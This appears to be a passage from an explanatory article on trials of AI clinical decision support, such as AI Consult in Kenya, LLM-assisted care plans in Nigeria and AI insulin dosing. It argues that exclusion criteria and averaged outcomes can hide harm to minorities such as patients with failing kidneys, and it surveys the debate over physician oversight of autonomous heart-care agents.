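The largest trial in places with few doctors tested AI help for health workers. The tool, AI Consult, is based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks the notes of clinical officers, who treat patients in Kenya but are not doctors. In an earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians who used the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes the trial, which included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days in 2.2% of visits with the AI and 2.0% without it, according to ReachMD, although the AI group had better notes and treatment plans.

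The trial was too small to rule out a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point in either direction. Most patients in such clinics recover whatever care they get, and 14 days is too short to measure some benefits. In a Michigan Public (2026) report, a clinical officer says she would have missed a child's heart defect without the tool. Finding it may matter greatly to him, but probably not within two weeks. Still, the result is a reason not to treat fewer errors on paper as proof that patients are healthier.

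In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a different design at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers wrote a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A doctor on site then treated the same patient and judged the plans without knowing which had involved the AI. Because the doctor protects patients from bad plans, the design suits early testing, but it can't measure what would happen to patients without a doctor.

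None of these trials gave patients doses chosen by a language model with no clinician involved, and none compared AI advice with no care at all. Even for insulin, there is little evidence. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and included only seven, one of them with six participants. It found no increase in severe low glucose and concluded that AI-assisted insulin systems are safe, but the trials were too small and short to support that conclusion about rare harms.

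### The patients whom trials leave out

The exclusions are a bigger problem than the size. Three trials besides Ying and colleagues' list their criteria for excluding patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* tested a learned insulin-dosing policy in hospital, and *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients* tested insulin pumps on general wards. *Efficacy of Save Medical Corporation (SMC)–01, a Smartphone App* tested an app that helps people manage type 2 diabetes without insulin. Two of the trials set a limit on estimated kidney filtration, which is usually above 90 mL/min in healthy young adults.

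| System | Kidney disease | Pregnancy | Other exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI insulin doses, Ying and colleagues | Severe disease | Excluded | Body mass index of 45 or more, severe heart or liver disease |
| Learned insulin policy | Not among the listed exclusions | Excluded | Body mass index of 45 or more, age over 75 |
| Insulin pumps on wards | Filtration below 30 | Excluded | More than 100 units of insulin a day, significant liver failure |
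| Diabetes app | Filtration below 45 | Excluded | Unstable heart failure, long-term use of certain drugs |

The app trial excluded people taking certain drugs, including loop diuretics such as furosemide, so the woman at home could not have joined it even before her kidneys failed.

Researchers have good reasons for these limits, since an untested dose is most dangerous for the people they exclude and a small trial gives clearer results if its patients are similar. But the product may then reach people unlike those who benefited in the trial. The speaker trial had few medical exclusions, but only 32 of the 330 people whom Nayak and colleagues screened completed enrolment, too few to include many unusual patients.

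ADVOCATE could improve on this. The solicitation calls for studies with enough older adults and with patients who match the agent's intended use. Kidney disease is common among people with heart failure, so a trial that excluded patients with kidney disease would leave out many of the agent's likely users.

### A better average and a harmed minority

Suppose 10,000 people have nobody to adjust their medicine, and an AI starts advising them. For 9,800 of them, the advice reduces the chance of a hospital admission over the next year from 10% to 8%. The other 200 have failing kidneys that the AI doesn't know about, and the advice raises their risk from 20% to 40%.

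| Group | People | Admitted without advice | Admitted with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kidneys | 9,800 | 980 | 784 |
| Failing kidneys | 200 | 40 | 80 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,020 | 864 |

The advice reduces hospital admissions by 156 overall, or 15%, but 40 more people with failing kidneys go to hospital. A trial that excluded people with kidney failure would show a 20% fall and no sign of harm. A trial that included everyone, with 500 people in each group, would have about ten people with failing kidneys per group. About two of the ten would go to hospital without the advice and four with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

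Protecting the minority doesn't have to make the average worse. Suppose a rule requires a recent kidney test, and as a result the AI refuses to advise 180 of the 200 people with failing kidneys and 980 of the others. Admissions among people with failing kidneys fall from 80 to 44, and total admissions fall from 864 to about 848. The total would stay below 864 until the rule turned away about 1,800 of the others. Up to that point, the rule lowers admissions both among people with failing kidneys and overall, so a developer couldn't cite the average to justify leaving it out.

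### Whether the average justifies the harm

Where no affordable test or rule can identify the people at risk, helping most patients still conflicts with protecting them. Medicine often accepts such conflicts. Regulators approve drugs that help most patients and seriously harm a few. Withholding a drug also harms people, though they are harder to count.

One argument for accepting the harm is that people might reasonably agree to the advice in advance, even though it will turn out badly for some. If none of the 10,000 can tell whether her kidneys are failing, each has the same reason to want the advice, because it cuts her risk of admission from 10.2% to 8.6%. The argument weakens as soon as somebody can tell the groups apart. A person with known kidney failure faces a risk of 40% with the advice and 20% without it, and the benefit to others gives her no reason to follow it. For the same reason,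 drug labels name the people who shouldn't take the drug.

The argument also depends on people knowing the risk they are taking. If an app recommends a dose without disclosing that its trials excluded people with kidney disease, users with kidney disease have had no chance to agree to that risk.

The organisations involved mostly argue about oversight instead. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* quotes John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation. He welcomes AI that helps doctors reach more patients, but says that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight "raises serious concerns about patient safety". Utah's medical licensing board went further and asked the state to suspend its prescription pilot.

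The American Heart Association, a charity that campaigns for heart patients and also represents professionals, supports ADVOCATE as a rigorous test of different approaches but doesn't regard AI as a replacement for cardiologists. A patient who has waited months for a dose increase has a strong reason to want the agent, while one with unstable kidneys has a strong reason to want a doctor to check it.

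The developers' main argument is the shortage of clinicians. Tempus says the health system has too few people to deliver the care patients need, and describes an agent that can work without direct human intervention. Atman Health shares the goal but is more explicit about the danger. Its co-founder Rahul Deo warns that one wrong adjustment to heart failure treatment can cause kidney injury or a dangerous heart rhythm. The company therefore uses rules instead of the language model to make clinical decisions, so a doctor can see which rule produced each one.

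Both companies would profit from autonomous agents, and doctors have a professional interest in remaining necessary, so neither side is a neutral judge of the risk. Their positions are also closer than they seem, since the developers plan to call in clinicians and the doctors' association wants wider access. None of these statements sets a limit on harm to a minority. ARPA-H's limit on serious errors comes closest, but it is also an average. If there were a separate limit for patients with poor kidney function, the developers would have to measure the harm to those patients before anyone had to decide whether to accept it.
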